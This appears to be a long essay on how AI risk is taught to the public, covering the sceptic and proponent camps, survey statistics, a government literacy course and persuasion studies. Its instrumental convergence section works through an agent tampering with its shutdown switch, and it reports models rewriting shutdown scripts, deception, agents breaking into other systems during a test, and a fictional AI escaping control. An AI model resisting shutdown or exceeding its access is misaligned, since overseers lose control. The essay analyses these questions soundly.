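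The limits of tests matter to both camps for opposite reasons. Sceptics worry that tests make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling memorized knowledge, which language models do well, and is weak evidence of whether a model can practise law. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors noticed that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

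Proponents worry that tests make AI look safer than it is, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Tests could overstate both the ability and the safety of the same model, which might do worse work in a law office than its exam score suggests and behave less safely on an open network than it did in safety tests.

Finally, both could teach who makes decisions about AI now, before students debate who should make them. A company decides whether to run a risky test or release a model. A hospital decides whether to buy the model, and a regulator may be able to stop either of them. Self-driving cars make a good case study because the decisions had visible results. California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious.

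### What the camps dispute

The most open dispute is over timelines. BlueDot's page quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything "shortly after 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of decades partly on the history of electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electricity before it made them more productive.

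In principle both forecasts could be right, since one concerns what AI can do and the other how long the economy takes to use it. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from proponents, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and denies that progress in AI has strict speed limits. Since nobody can settle this now, a course should present it as open. BlueDot Impact doesn't always do so. Its 90-minute course for the general public, *The Future of AI*, gives people who finish it a certificate showing that they understand AI's "future trajectory".

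The dispute over extinction is partly about what kind of uncertainty people face. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would probably not settle the odds.

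A speculative risk can still deserve attention, though a student might hear "speculative" as "negligible". Astronomers kept measuring when an asteroid had a 2% chance of impact, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top priority. The AI Futures Project objects to their proposal to give speculative risks a lower priority in the meantime. I think the asteroid example helps the proponents more than its authors intended, though it is a better argument for research than for a ban.

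The dispute over how much weight to give present harms is about values as well as facts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then bias, lost jobs, inequality and surveillance become far more important than catastrophe. Summaries can easily omit that condition. They also admit that protecting against one future can make the other worse. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power. Sharing the models openly would spread power, but it might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

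A syllabus can cover both discrimination and existential risk, as an AI course in the University of Glasgow's *Free online courses* does. However, the teacher still has to divide the time between them, and one who spends nine hours of a ten-hour course on one kind of harm has taken a side in the dispute.

The most technical dispute is about goal-seeking systems, and it is hard to follow without knowing the argument called instrumental convergence.

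### Instrumental convergence, in full

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later gave it its name. The argument has four premises:

1. A system chooses actions by how well they serve some goal, and works towards that goal over many steps.
2. For nearly any such goal, certain means are useful, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, and gaining money, computing power or access to other systems.
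3. The system is capable enough to recognise this and to obtain those means.
4. Nothing in its training makes it hold back, and nothing in its surroundings stops it.

If all four premises hold, systems with very different goals will seek the same means, even where their owners would object. The first three premises show only that these means would be useful to a system, and the fourth is needed to conclude that the system will seek them. Concluding that this would lead to extinction requires a further premise, that the system gains enough power to overcome everyone who tries to stop it.

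Suppose someone asks an AI agent to negotiate the purchase of a used car over a week. The agent has a 90% chance of closing the deal if it keeps running and no chance if its owner switches it off. There is a 20% chance of a shutdown, so the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If the agent can tamper with the switch and cut the chance of a shutdown to 5%, its chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. An agent whose only goal is to close the deal will tamper with the switch, even if it has no fear of death or wish for power.

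Now suppose the agent's training subtracts 20 points for tampering with the switch. The agent would gain 13.5 points and lose 20, so it would leave the switch alone. Much of the dispute is about whether developers can reliably build in such a penalty for situations they haven't thought of, or put the switch out of the agent's reach.

The strongest sceptical reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who address the best-known illustration of the argument, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible that takes over the world's resources to do it. They argue that even if AI becomes highly capable, nobody would give such a system the power it needs, because organizations let a technology make important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but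 its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory.

This reply is mainly an objection to the fourth premise. It also draws on ordinary security practice, such as giving a system only the access its task requires. Bender and Hanna would object to the first premise, because they don't think a program that produces text has goals. That objection is weaker than it looks, because the premise is about how a system selects its actions. An agent can pursue a task for days whether or not it wants anything.

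Proponents answer with Bostrom's worry that a capable system could fool its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models. They call it an engineering problem and expect developers to have the advantage, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough.

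Both sides can point to experiments from 2025. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, rewrote the shutdown script to keep running, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Proponents took this as evidence for the second premise. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then re-examined the set-up and told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority over the maths. The resistance disappeared, which suggests that the models had been trying to follow conflicting instructions. Palisade later reported that a few models still resisted under clearer instructions, so the question remains open, but the first headlines were overstated.

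The main case from 2026 is the Hugging Face incident. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how their test's scoring program worked. This fits the argument well, because they sought access to other computers as a means to a goal that was not itself sinister. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a darker conclusion in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that the scariest part was "communication and selflessness among machines", and that he now worried more about humans losing a conflict with them.

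Instrumental convergence implies that agents will protect themselves, but only as a means to their goals. Selfless behaviour is therefore not evidence against it, since one agent in a large group may serve the group's task better by sacrificing itself. But if both selfish and selfless behaviour would fit the argument, neither is strong evidence for it.

Sceptics can reply that Dubach's second column explains most of the incident. OpenAI had switched off some guardrails, and the test environment had a way out. The remedy would be better containment, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the break-in fits poorly with their claim that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, and with their example of a robot that fails harmlessly in an early trial. OpenAI's agents harmed another company while still in an early trial.

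The break-in shows that capable agents will sometimes use forbidden means to reach an assigned goal. It can't show convergence, because convergence is a claim about many different goals and these agents were all working on hacking tests. A better experiment would be to give one model a hundred unrelated tasks with clear instructions and check whether it keeps acquiring access and resisting shutdown. A class could design that experiment even if half of the students expected to find neither behavior.

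### How a survey number can mislead

Most lessons on extinction include a number, often from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered this question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

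A campaigner could say that the average AI researcher sees a 16% chance of disaster, and a company could say that the typical researcher sees only 5%. Both would be quoting the survey accurately. The following ten answers, which are invented, show how this can happen:

1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 30, 98

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2, but eight of the ten people gave a number below that and nobody gave one close to it. Without the answer of 98, the mean would be 7.1 and the median would still be 5.

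The median can also mislead. If the last three people had all answered 98, three in ten would be nearly certain of disaster, but the median would still be 5. The mean is useful for someone who has no idea which of the ten to believe. If they give each an equal chance of being right, they should put the risk at the mean, 16.2%. A good lesson shows the whole list, or at least both the median and the mean. Students shouldn't take the invented list as showing what researchers think, because real answers could be distributed in many other ways and have the same median and mean.

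Students also tend to mistake a probability for a share of researchers. A median estimate of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, not that one in twenty expects it.

The wording of the survey question needs as much attention as the answer. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, which humanity could survive, and it set no deadline. When the survey asked a different group about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. The narrower question should not get a higher answer, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. The wording apparently affected the answers, or the groups differed, so the numbers are less precise than they look. Aaron Scher probably had the 10% figure in mind.

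### Equal time and false balance

A course should not divide its time between camps, even equally, because most of the common core does not need an opposing side. For example, finding someone to argue that Epic's sepsis tool worked well would be false balance of the kind that Seth Baum described with smoking.

Equal time also implies that there are two camps of roughly equal size with one position each, which the survey doesn't show. Someone who answers 5% might consider the risk intolerable or too uncertain to act on, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. Among sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor take AI's growing capabilities seriously, while Bender and Hanna doubt that "AI" is a useful word.

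It makes more sense to divide teaching time by claim, and to give the best arguments on both sides comparable time wherever informed people still disagree. For instrumental convergence, that means comparable time for the four premises and for the reply about earned trust. Proponents may object that extinction deserves more time because so much is at stake, and sceptics that even half is far too much for a speculative risk when people are losing jobs now. Both objections depend on an answer to the disputed question, so neither can settle how to teach it. A specialized course may still spend most of its hours on one danger, as a course on earthquakes does, if its organizers tell applicants so.

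Waiting for experts to agree won't solve the problem either. Baum hoped experts could work towards a consensus and then publicise it, but Narayanan and Kapoor think consensus on AI risk is unlikely because the camps differ in their worldviews and in what they accept as evidence.

The order and selection of material matter as much as the time spent on it. BlueDot's participants reach the objections after spending weeks, or several long days, thinking about how AI could cause catastrophe. By then they see an objection as something to overcome. It would be fairer to put each objection next to the claim it concerns, so that people read about earned trust in the same session as loss of control.

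Teaching from sceptical material can be one-sided too. A course page from Aalborg University in Denmark lists Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as required reading and includes the question of whether AI is "normal" or exceptional, a very good one for future officials. But it recommends assigning only Parts I and IV, on the speed of progress and on policy, which leaves out the argument about misalignment in Part III. Students who read only the assigned parts will learn that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands, but not why they consider an AI takeover so speculative. Reading Part III and the AI Futures Project's reply to it would take about one more evening.

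## Courses and campaigns for the general public

The US Department of Labor's free course, "Make America AI-Ready", takes about 70 minutes, so it can reach the many people who wouldn't spend 25 hours on a course on AGI. Since its launch on 24 March 2026, anyone in the United States can text READY to 20202 and receive a ten-minute lesson each day for a week. The course works even on a flip phone, according to *Labor Department Launches Free ‘Make America AI Ready’ Course for US Workers* (Ticong, 2026). The department hopes to reach Americans who are sceptical of the technology, according to *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (Axios, 2026).

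### Seven days of text messages

Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues at Princeton University took the course and published a critique, *Make America AI Ready*, in May 2026. It also reprints nearly all of the lessons.

| Day | Main lesson | Risks it names | Exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI finds patterns and makes predictions | Answers that sound confident but are wrong | Play a drawing game with an AI that guesses |
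| 2 | AI learns from examples and feedback | Invented facts, bias, outdated information | Get a chatbot to mock you like a film trailer |
| 3 | Clear instructions get better results | None | Make a funny song |
| 4 | A good prompt has a goal, context and expectations | None | Photograph your fridge and ask for recipes |
| 5 | AI can play five roles, such as researcher or task helper | Trusting AI with medical or financial decisions | Ask for help with a problem at work |
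| 6 | Check results before using them | Realistic fake images, video and audio | Ask for local restaurants and check the answer |
| 7 | Protect data, verify, use judgment, stay responsible | Exposure of private or confidential data | Plan how to use AI at work or at home |

The best lessons use small, memorable mistakes. On day 2, a coworker submits a report without reading it, and it contains a statistic that the AI made up. Learners have to say who is responsible, and the correct answer is the coworker. On day 6, a chatbot recommends a Mexican restaurant, but the learner finds a nail salon there because the restaurant closed after the model's training data was collected.

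That answer is right about the report. But one of the wrong answers is the company that made the AI, and learners never see a case where the company is at fault. The experts in the MIT-hosted Delphi study gave developers of general-purpose models some of the highest scores for responsibility. On day 3, a friend complains that AI gave him useless junk, and the expected answer is that his prompt was probably too vague. Learners also read that better results are "completely in your control", one day after learning that AI can invent sources, which no prompt can rule out.

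The gaps follow from the U.S. Department of Labor's definition of AI literacy, which covers knowing what AI tools can do, using them for everyday tasks, giving them clear instructions, reviewing the results and following workplace rules. Someone could have all five skills and still not know what to do when an employer uses AI to reject her job application.

The reprinted lessons don't mention fraud either. That is harder to excuse, because the advice "If a relative phones and asks for money, hang up and ring back" fits in one text message and nobody in either camp would object to it. On day 6, learners instead practise looking for strange hands and unnatural sound, which will help less as fakes improve.

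Catastrophic risk appears only as a joke in the course from the Department of Labor's AI-Ready initiative. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* quotes the first lesson on how to picture generative AI: "Think less sci-fi robot plotting for world domination", and more a smart digital assistant. A beginners' course can reasonably leave out extinction, but this joke dismisses a disputed risk without giving a reason.

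### What the Princeton critics found

One of the six critics is Arvind Narayanan, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology" and a leading sceptic of catastrophic risk. He and his colleagues call the course a useful start. They like that it needs no app or account, and that learners repeatedly hear that they must check what AI produces. They consider human responsibility one of its most important messages. They also think it explains AI's limits honestly and at the right level for beginners.

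Their most serious complaint is that the privacy advice comes on day 7, after learners have spent days practising something close to the opposite. That day's lesson tells learners never to give an AI tool their passwords, Social Security number, medical records or confidential work data, and the quiz adds full income details and account numbers. But day 4 presents sharing your own data as a "power move", with examples such as pasting in a CV or listing monthly expenses. A day 5 quiz question describes someone asking AI about a medical symptom, and gives the best approach as using the answer to prepare for a visit to a doctor.

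Two of the critics' other examples look weaker when compared with the lessons they reprint. They write that day 3 urges people to upload a photo, a PDF or a voice recording, but the lesson only mentions that prompts can include images, documents and voice. They also write that learners must share their address on day 6, but the exercise asks only for their area, which could be a whole city. The day 5 exercise is a stronger example, but the critics don't use it. It has learners put a problem from work into a chatbot and "add details". A payroll clerk could easily break her employer's rules by doing this, and the lesson on confidential data comes two days later.

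Castleman and colleagues would teach privacy earlier, explain settings such as temporary chats, and describe what can go wrong. They don't want a stricter ban, because AI tools can be more useful when they have more information about the user. Day 7 already contains a good rule of thumb, "share the task, not the secrets", which belongs on day 1.

The critics also find the quizzes too easy. One question asks why AI states falsehoods with confidence, and one of the wrong answers is that it "likes making things up to test you". The critics also found that right and wrong answers received much the same reply. They suggest questions without a single correct answer. In one example, an employer makes everyone use AI, which may let the employer monitor their productivity, and learners have to work out their options.

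That example illustrates the largest omission the critics identify. The department exists to protect workers, but its course says very little about how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss them. They want a follow-up course to cover this, along with bias, surveillance and the power of a few large technology companies. A leading sceptic of catastrophe is therefore asking the government to teach more about the dangers of AI. The list leaves out loss of control, so proponents could support every addition and still think the most important topic is missing.

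In *Can the Department of Labor's AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?*, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas notes that the course also leaves out sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. If learners follow the course's advice to use AI for weighing up options, the chatbot may simply endorse the option they already prefer. The firm also points out that the most engaging exercises need an internet connection, although the department chose to deliver the course by text message to reach people without one.

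### Who pays for the course, and who gains

The department developed the course with Arist, a company that sells workplace training. According to Arist's announcement, Amazon supports the course by supplying cloud services, and Meta by helping to advertise it on Meta's apps. The announcement does not give the cost of the course or each partner's share of it.

The advertising reached at least one learner, the software developer who wrote *An Instagram ad promised me a free AI course* (Cordero). She suspected a scam, checked, signed up and was impressed. The last message she received linked to starter courses from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Microsoft. Castleman and colleagues report that the final lesson also sent people to an Arist-sponsored AI summit with the self-help speakers Tony Robbins and Dean Graziosi. They think people who follow a federal agency's recommendations deserve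 to know who benefits.

It is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the lessons. One critic ran passages through Pangram, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text, and it rated them 100% AI-generated. The critics rightly treat this as weak evidence, but they suspect that the lessons contradict each other because someone generated each one separately. Arist lists "AI-powered course creation" among its services. If AI did write the lessons, the department didn't follow its own day 6 advice to check AI output before using it.

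These commercial interests don't make the nail salon lesson wrong, but they do fit with a final exercise in which learners plan how to use AI more. In *US Department of Labor launches ‘Make America AI-Ready’ initiative*, Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer said that workers should learn the skills to "benefit from the opportunities that the AI economy presents". The main aim is adoption, with some self-protection.

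### A bill that would teach consumers

In May 2025, two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, which would give the secretary of commerce 180 days to set up a broader campaign.

The campaign would explain where people already meet AI, from route planning to automated decisions by companies. It would cover what AI products can and can't do, what to ask sellers, how people can protect their personal data and their rights under existing law. It would also teach people to identify deepfakes and chatbot text, and tell them about jobs in AI. Officials would have to find the groups most exposed to AI-enabled fraud, such as older people, and "inoculate" them against it. Inoculating them resembles Seth Baum's advice to warn people about a falsehood before they hear it, and would fill the most obvious gap in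 the text-message course.

According to its long title, the bill provides for information on the "risks" of AI, but the word doesn't appear in its list of duties, and the bill doesn't mention catastrophic risk. It centers on "AI consumer literacy", which helps people make responsible decisions about acquiring and using AI products. Consumers can return a bad product or refuse to buy it, but neither option protects them from a company that runs a dangerous test. For that, they would also need to know who regulates the company and how to influence the regulator.

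Commerce would have to measure how many people the campaign reaches, how much they engage with it, whether they adopt good practices and how satisfied they are with the materials. Only the adoption of good practices comes close to showing whether the campaign works, because a campaign could reach and satisfy everyone it targets without reducing their losses to fraud. None of the four measures directly tests understanding.

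The bill authorises no new money, so the department would have to pay for television and radio messages from its existing budget. It could bring in companies or charities to help distribute the material. The campaign would end five years after the bill became law.

The campaign's supporters hope it will increase trust as well as understanding. The announcement of the House version, Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Reps. Barragán, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Public Understanding* (2026), includes both aims in its headline. Random Lengths News' *Barragán, Obernolte Propose AI Transparency Measure to Build Public Trust* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which only 13% of adults thought they had substantial control over AI's role in their lives. But better understanding can reduce trust, since someone who learns that chatbots invent sources should trust them less. The campaign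 would also give people advice about products, while many of the adults in Pew's survey probably want a say in decisions that other people make.

The bill has made little progress. A Senate committee sent an earlier version to the full chamber in December 2024, according to the U.S. Congress, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The current House version was introduced and referred to committee on 20 January 2026. In June 2026, Congress Docket's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2026), an unofficial tracker, showed no further action on the House bill and none on the Senate bill since May 2025. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them first.

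### AI literacy in schools

In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, and planned a final version for 2026. Code.org, an American non-profit with donors from the technology industry, supported the work. The framework could have influence well beyond Europe, because the OECD plans to include media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds.

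The draft has 22 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Its definition of AI literacy includes critically evaluating AI's benefits, risks and ethical implications. Most of the specific risks come under engaging with AI, where pupils learn to decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI produces, explain how AI can amplify bias in society, and describe how much energy and natural resources it uses. Under managing AI, they decide whether a task calls for AI at all. This is a better question than any in the text-message course, which usually teaches people to fix a poor result by writing a better prompt.

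None of the 22 competences is about extinction or loss of human control. One requires pupils to analyse how well the use of an AI system fits human values, and a teacher could choose to discuss alignment there.

### Naming a risk and noticing it

Students may be able to list the risks of AI but fail to recognise one when they encounter it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, looked for this gap by surveying 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025. Nearly all were students, recruited mainly at a private American university, and 116 were in computer science or data science programmes.

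The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also read about ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits and a platform that ranks job applicants. Without being told what the risk was, they rated how risky each use seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

Students were more concerned about the named risks, which averaged 3.70, than about the scenarios, which averaged 2.98, though the paper also gives the second figure as 3.10. Concern about privacy fell from 3.98 as a named risk to 3.14 in the smart home scenario. Concern about psychological effects fell from 3.63 to 2.38 in the scenario about an assistant that manages people's routines. Concern about bias was only slightly lower in the hiring platform scenario, and the difference could be due to chance.

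Students were least willing to adopt the uses they considered riskiest. Automated drones that respond to threats scored 2.95 for willingness, while a learning platform that adapts to each pupil scored 3.86. Computer science and data science students were more concerned about named risks than the 23 students from other fields, but in the scenarios they saw no more risk than the others and were more willing to adopt the systems. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity makes people overconfident.

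The scores don't show that students overlook danger, because the researchers had no independent judgment of how dangerous each system was. "Privacy" covers everything from targeted adverts to stolen medical files, while the smart-home assistant is a single product, so a student who gives privacy a 4 and the assistant a 3 may be right about both. The researchers also conclude that technical education evens out differences between men and women in how they see risk. Men and women in this sample were about equally concerned, but the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether teaching had anything to do with it.

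Their practical advice is still good. They want students to look for risks in realistic, unlabeled cases. The Labor Department could do this by text message, showing learners an ordinary chatbot request that happens to include a customer's account number and asking whether they would send it.

The 12 risks did not include extinction or loss of control. The closest items were autonomous weapons and a catch-all, "general AI risks". The catch-all received the lowest score, 2.99, perhaps because people find it hard to worry about a danger that nobody has described to them.

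### Campaigns by proponents

On 3 October 2026, a group of online video creators launched Team Human, a campaign for a slowdown in AI development, with support from the Center for AI Safety. The creators include the science presenters Lindsay Nikole and Kyle Hill. The Center says they have more than 300 million subscribers combined. That total counts people once for each channel they follow, and many subscribers won't watch any given video. But if 1% did, that would still be about three million people.

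The creators asked their followers to sign a statement that AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it" and that countries should agree to slow it down. The Center will deliver the signatures to legislators. The campaign deals only with loss of control, and it needs viewers to agree with its position. Viewers who follow the argument but worry that a slowdown would entrench the biggest companies can't express that view through the petition. Devin Kim, the Center's president, says that AI development has had no meaningful democratic input so far. The petition provides some, but only from people who support a slowdown.

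The statement also appeals to "a chorus of experts". Many experts, including Yoshua Bengio, want a slowdown, but experts still haven't reached the consensus on superintelligence that Baum hoped for.

The Center doesn't say in its announcement what support it gave or whether it paid any of the creators. Viewers should have this information for the same reason that people taking the Labor Department's course should know about Arist's summit.

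The Center also helped run a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes. Bosko Kante, one of the organizers, said that a policy paper can tell you what AI might do, but "A song makes you feel it." The winning songs were about different concerns. First prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines make art, and second prize to one about handing over more and more of your life to AI. Only the third-prize song was about building something that nobody can control.

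*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies much more on argument. They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, but nobody can read those numbers to find out what the model will pursue, and it may pursue something its makers never intended. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, only for humans to invent sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have no reason to keep people alive, and that people would not get a second try after losing control of it.

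The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and eventually causes human extinction. The authors present this as one possible route to extinction and do not claim to predict the details. The story makes the danger easier to imagine, but a teacher who assigns these chapters should ask students which steps the argument needs, because they may otherwise remember the plot as a forecast.

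Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing superintelligence, and monitoring of even fairly small collections of advanced chips. They want ordinary readers to press their representatives for the ban and to join protests. Donations fund their institute, so it doesn't profit from selling AI, but its fundraising depends on people taking the danger seriously.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives readers far more of the reasoning than Team Human's statement has room for, and they can check each step. But Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain than most of their field. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because theirs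 depends on somebody building superintelligence. Cal Newport could accept the book's title and remain calm, since he doubts that anyone knows how to build it.

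## How teaching changes what the public believes

Several researchers and campaigners have tried to measure whether teaching changes what people know or believe. The Labor Department's count of people who text READY and Team Human's count of signatures don't measure this. The studies range from a short questionnaire, answered partly by the researcher's own friends and family, to experiments with thousands of strangers.

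### What a good test needs

A good test of a lesson's effect compares people who had the lesson with similar people who didn't. Suppose a teacher surveyed her evening class on AI risk at the start and end of July 2026. Her students would probably have become more worried about AI even without her lessons, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that month. To separate the effect of her lessons from that of the news, she would have to assign half the class at random to another subject and survey both halves on the same days.

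She should also ask again weeks or months later, because people vote and shop according to what they still believe then, and an answer given five minutes after a frightening film may change within hours.

The test should measure knowledge as well as concern. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review for organizations that work on existential risk, lists four purposes of communicating about a risk: helping people understand it, getting them to change their behaviour, building trust in the institutions that manage it, and giving people a part in decisions. Asking people how worried they are doesn't show whether they understand the risk. A student whose estimate of extinction rises from 5% to 30% may have followed an argument, or she may just have been frightened. The teacher could find out by asking her to explain the argument and the best reply to it.

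Finally, the test needs to avoid demand effects, in which people change their survey answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to hear. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about chatbots' health advice, is a good model. The researchers told participants only that the study concerned general attitudes to using AI for health information, and didn't mention its aim, its hypotheses or the existence of different groups. They also kept ethics questions out of a short quiz at the start so that it wouldn't hint at risks. Afterwards they explained the real purpose and gave everyone the full set of warnings.

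### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better.

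*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

The mean is a fairer summary than the median, and it rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. The median rose much more because the survey offered ranges instead of exact numbers. An answer of "40–60%" counted as 50% and an answer of "60–80%" counted as 70%, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

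Attendees who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they concede that two people are weak evidence. A reading experiment on AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found no clear effect.

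The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People whom Soares had just surprised might well decide that they had known very little beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of them also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered the questions before the talk but not after it. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the results from the remaining 89 overstate his effect.

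Kestin and Soares had no control group and didn't survey anyone later. Kestin was also the interviewer and Soares the speaker, and Soares runs an institute that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Anonymous polling gave attendees less reason to please him, but they almost certainly knew which answers he hoped for.

The attendees also became more confident in their estimates, most of all those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a well-prepared advocate can make people more confident without informing them better, and the survey had no question about knowledge that could rule this out.

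### Two tests by campaigners

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats of extinction, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

Everyone in these surveys answered the same question before and after reading or watching something about AI, so there was no control group. The Observatory also asked people to rank events that could cause human extinction, and counted a success whenever AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. Between 26% and 64% of people met that standard, depending on the article or video. But people who have just watched a clip about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when a survey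 asks what could cause extinction, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

The Observatory describes a higher estimate as greater "awareness", as though higher estimates were always more accurate. Participants' estimates began slightly below the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and ended above it, even though the survey's question was broader. Whether this change counts as learning depends on how likely extinction is.

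Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller pilot as a project for a BlueDot Impact course. He gave 100 Americans one of four texts each, which took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21% who said they were much more concerned. About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

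Wilson didn't ask how concerned participants were before they read his text. He asked how the reading had affected their concern, which is close to asking whether the text had worked. Twenty of the 100 participants were friends and family, whom he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, so they were especially well placed to guess what he hoped to hear.

He calls it a "definitive finding" that short texts can shift concern, citing an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228, which he describes as moderate. But *f* measures how far apart the four texts' average scores were, so it would have been zero if all four had doubled everyone's concern. The differences between the texts could also easily have been due to chance. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of instrumental convergence scored lowest, a difference worth testing again with more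 people.

The Observatory recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Wilson recruited 80 of his there. One reader of the Observatory's summary warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A campaign that works on them might not work on the general public.

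### Experiments with a comparison group

In one of the better tests, in 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander asked more than 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, found that an essay on AI risk raised concern by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and that its readers ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

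Alexander asked only half of his readers for their opinion before the essay, so the other half had no earlier answer to adjust. Both halves changed in the same way. One commenter objected that readers could tell whether an essay was meant to persuade them, and might have agreed with it a little more out of politeness. The readers were also fans of Alexander's blog, he had written one of the essays, and about a third of them didn't return for the follow-up.

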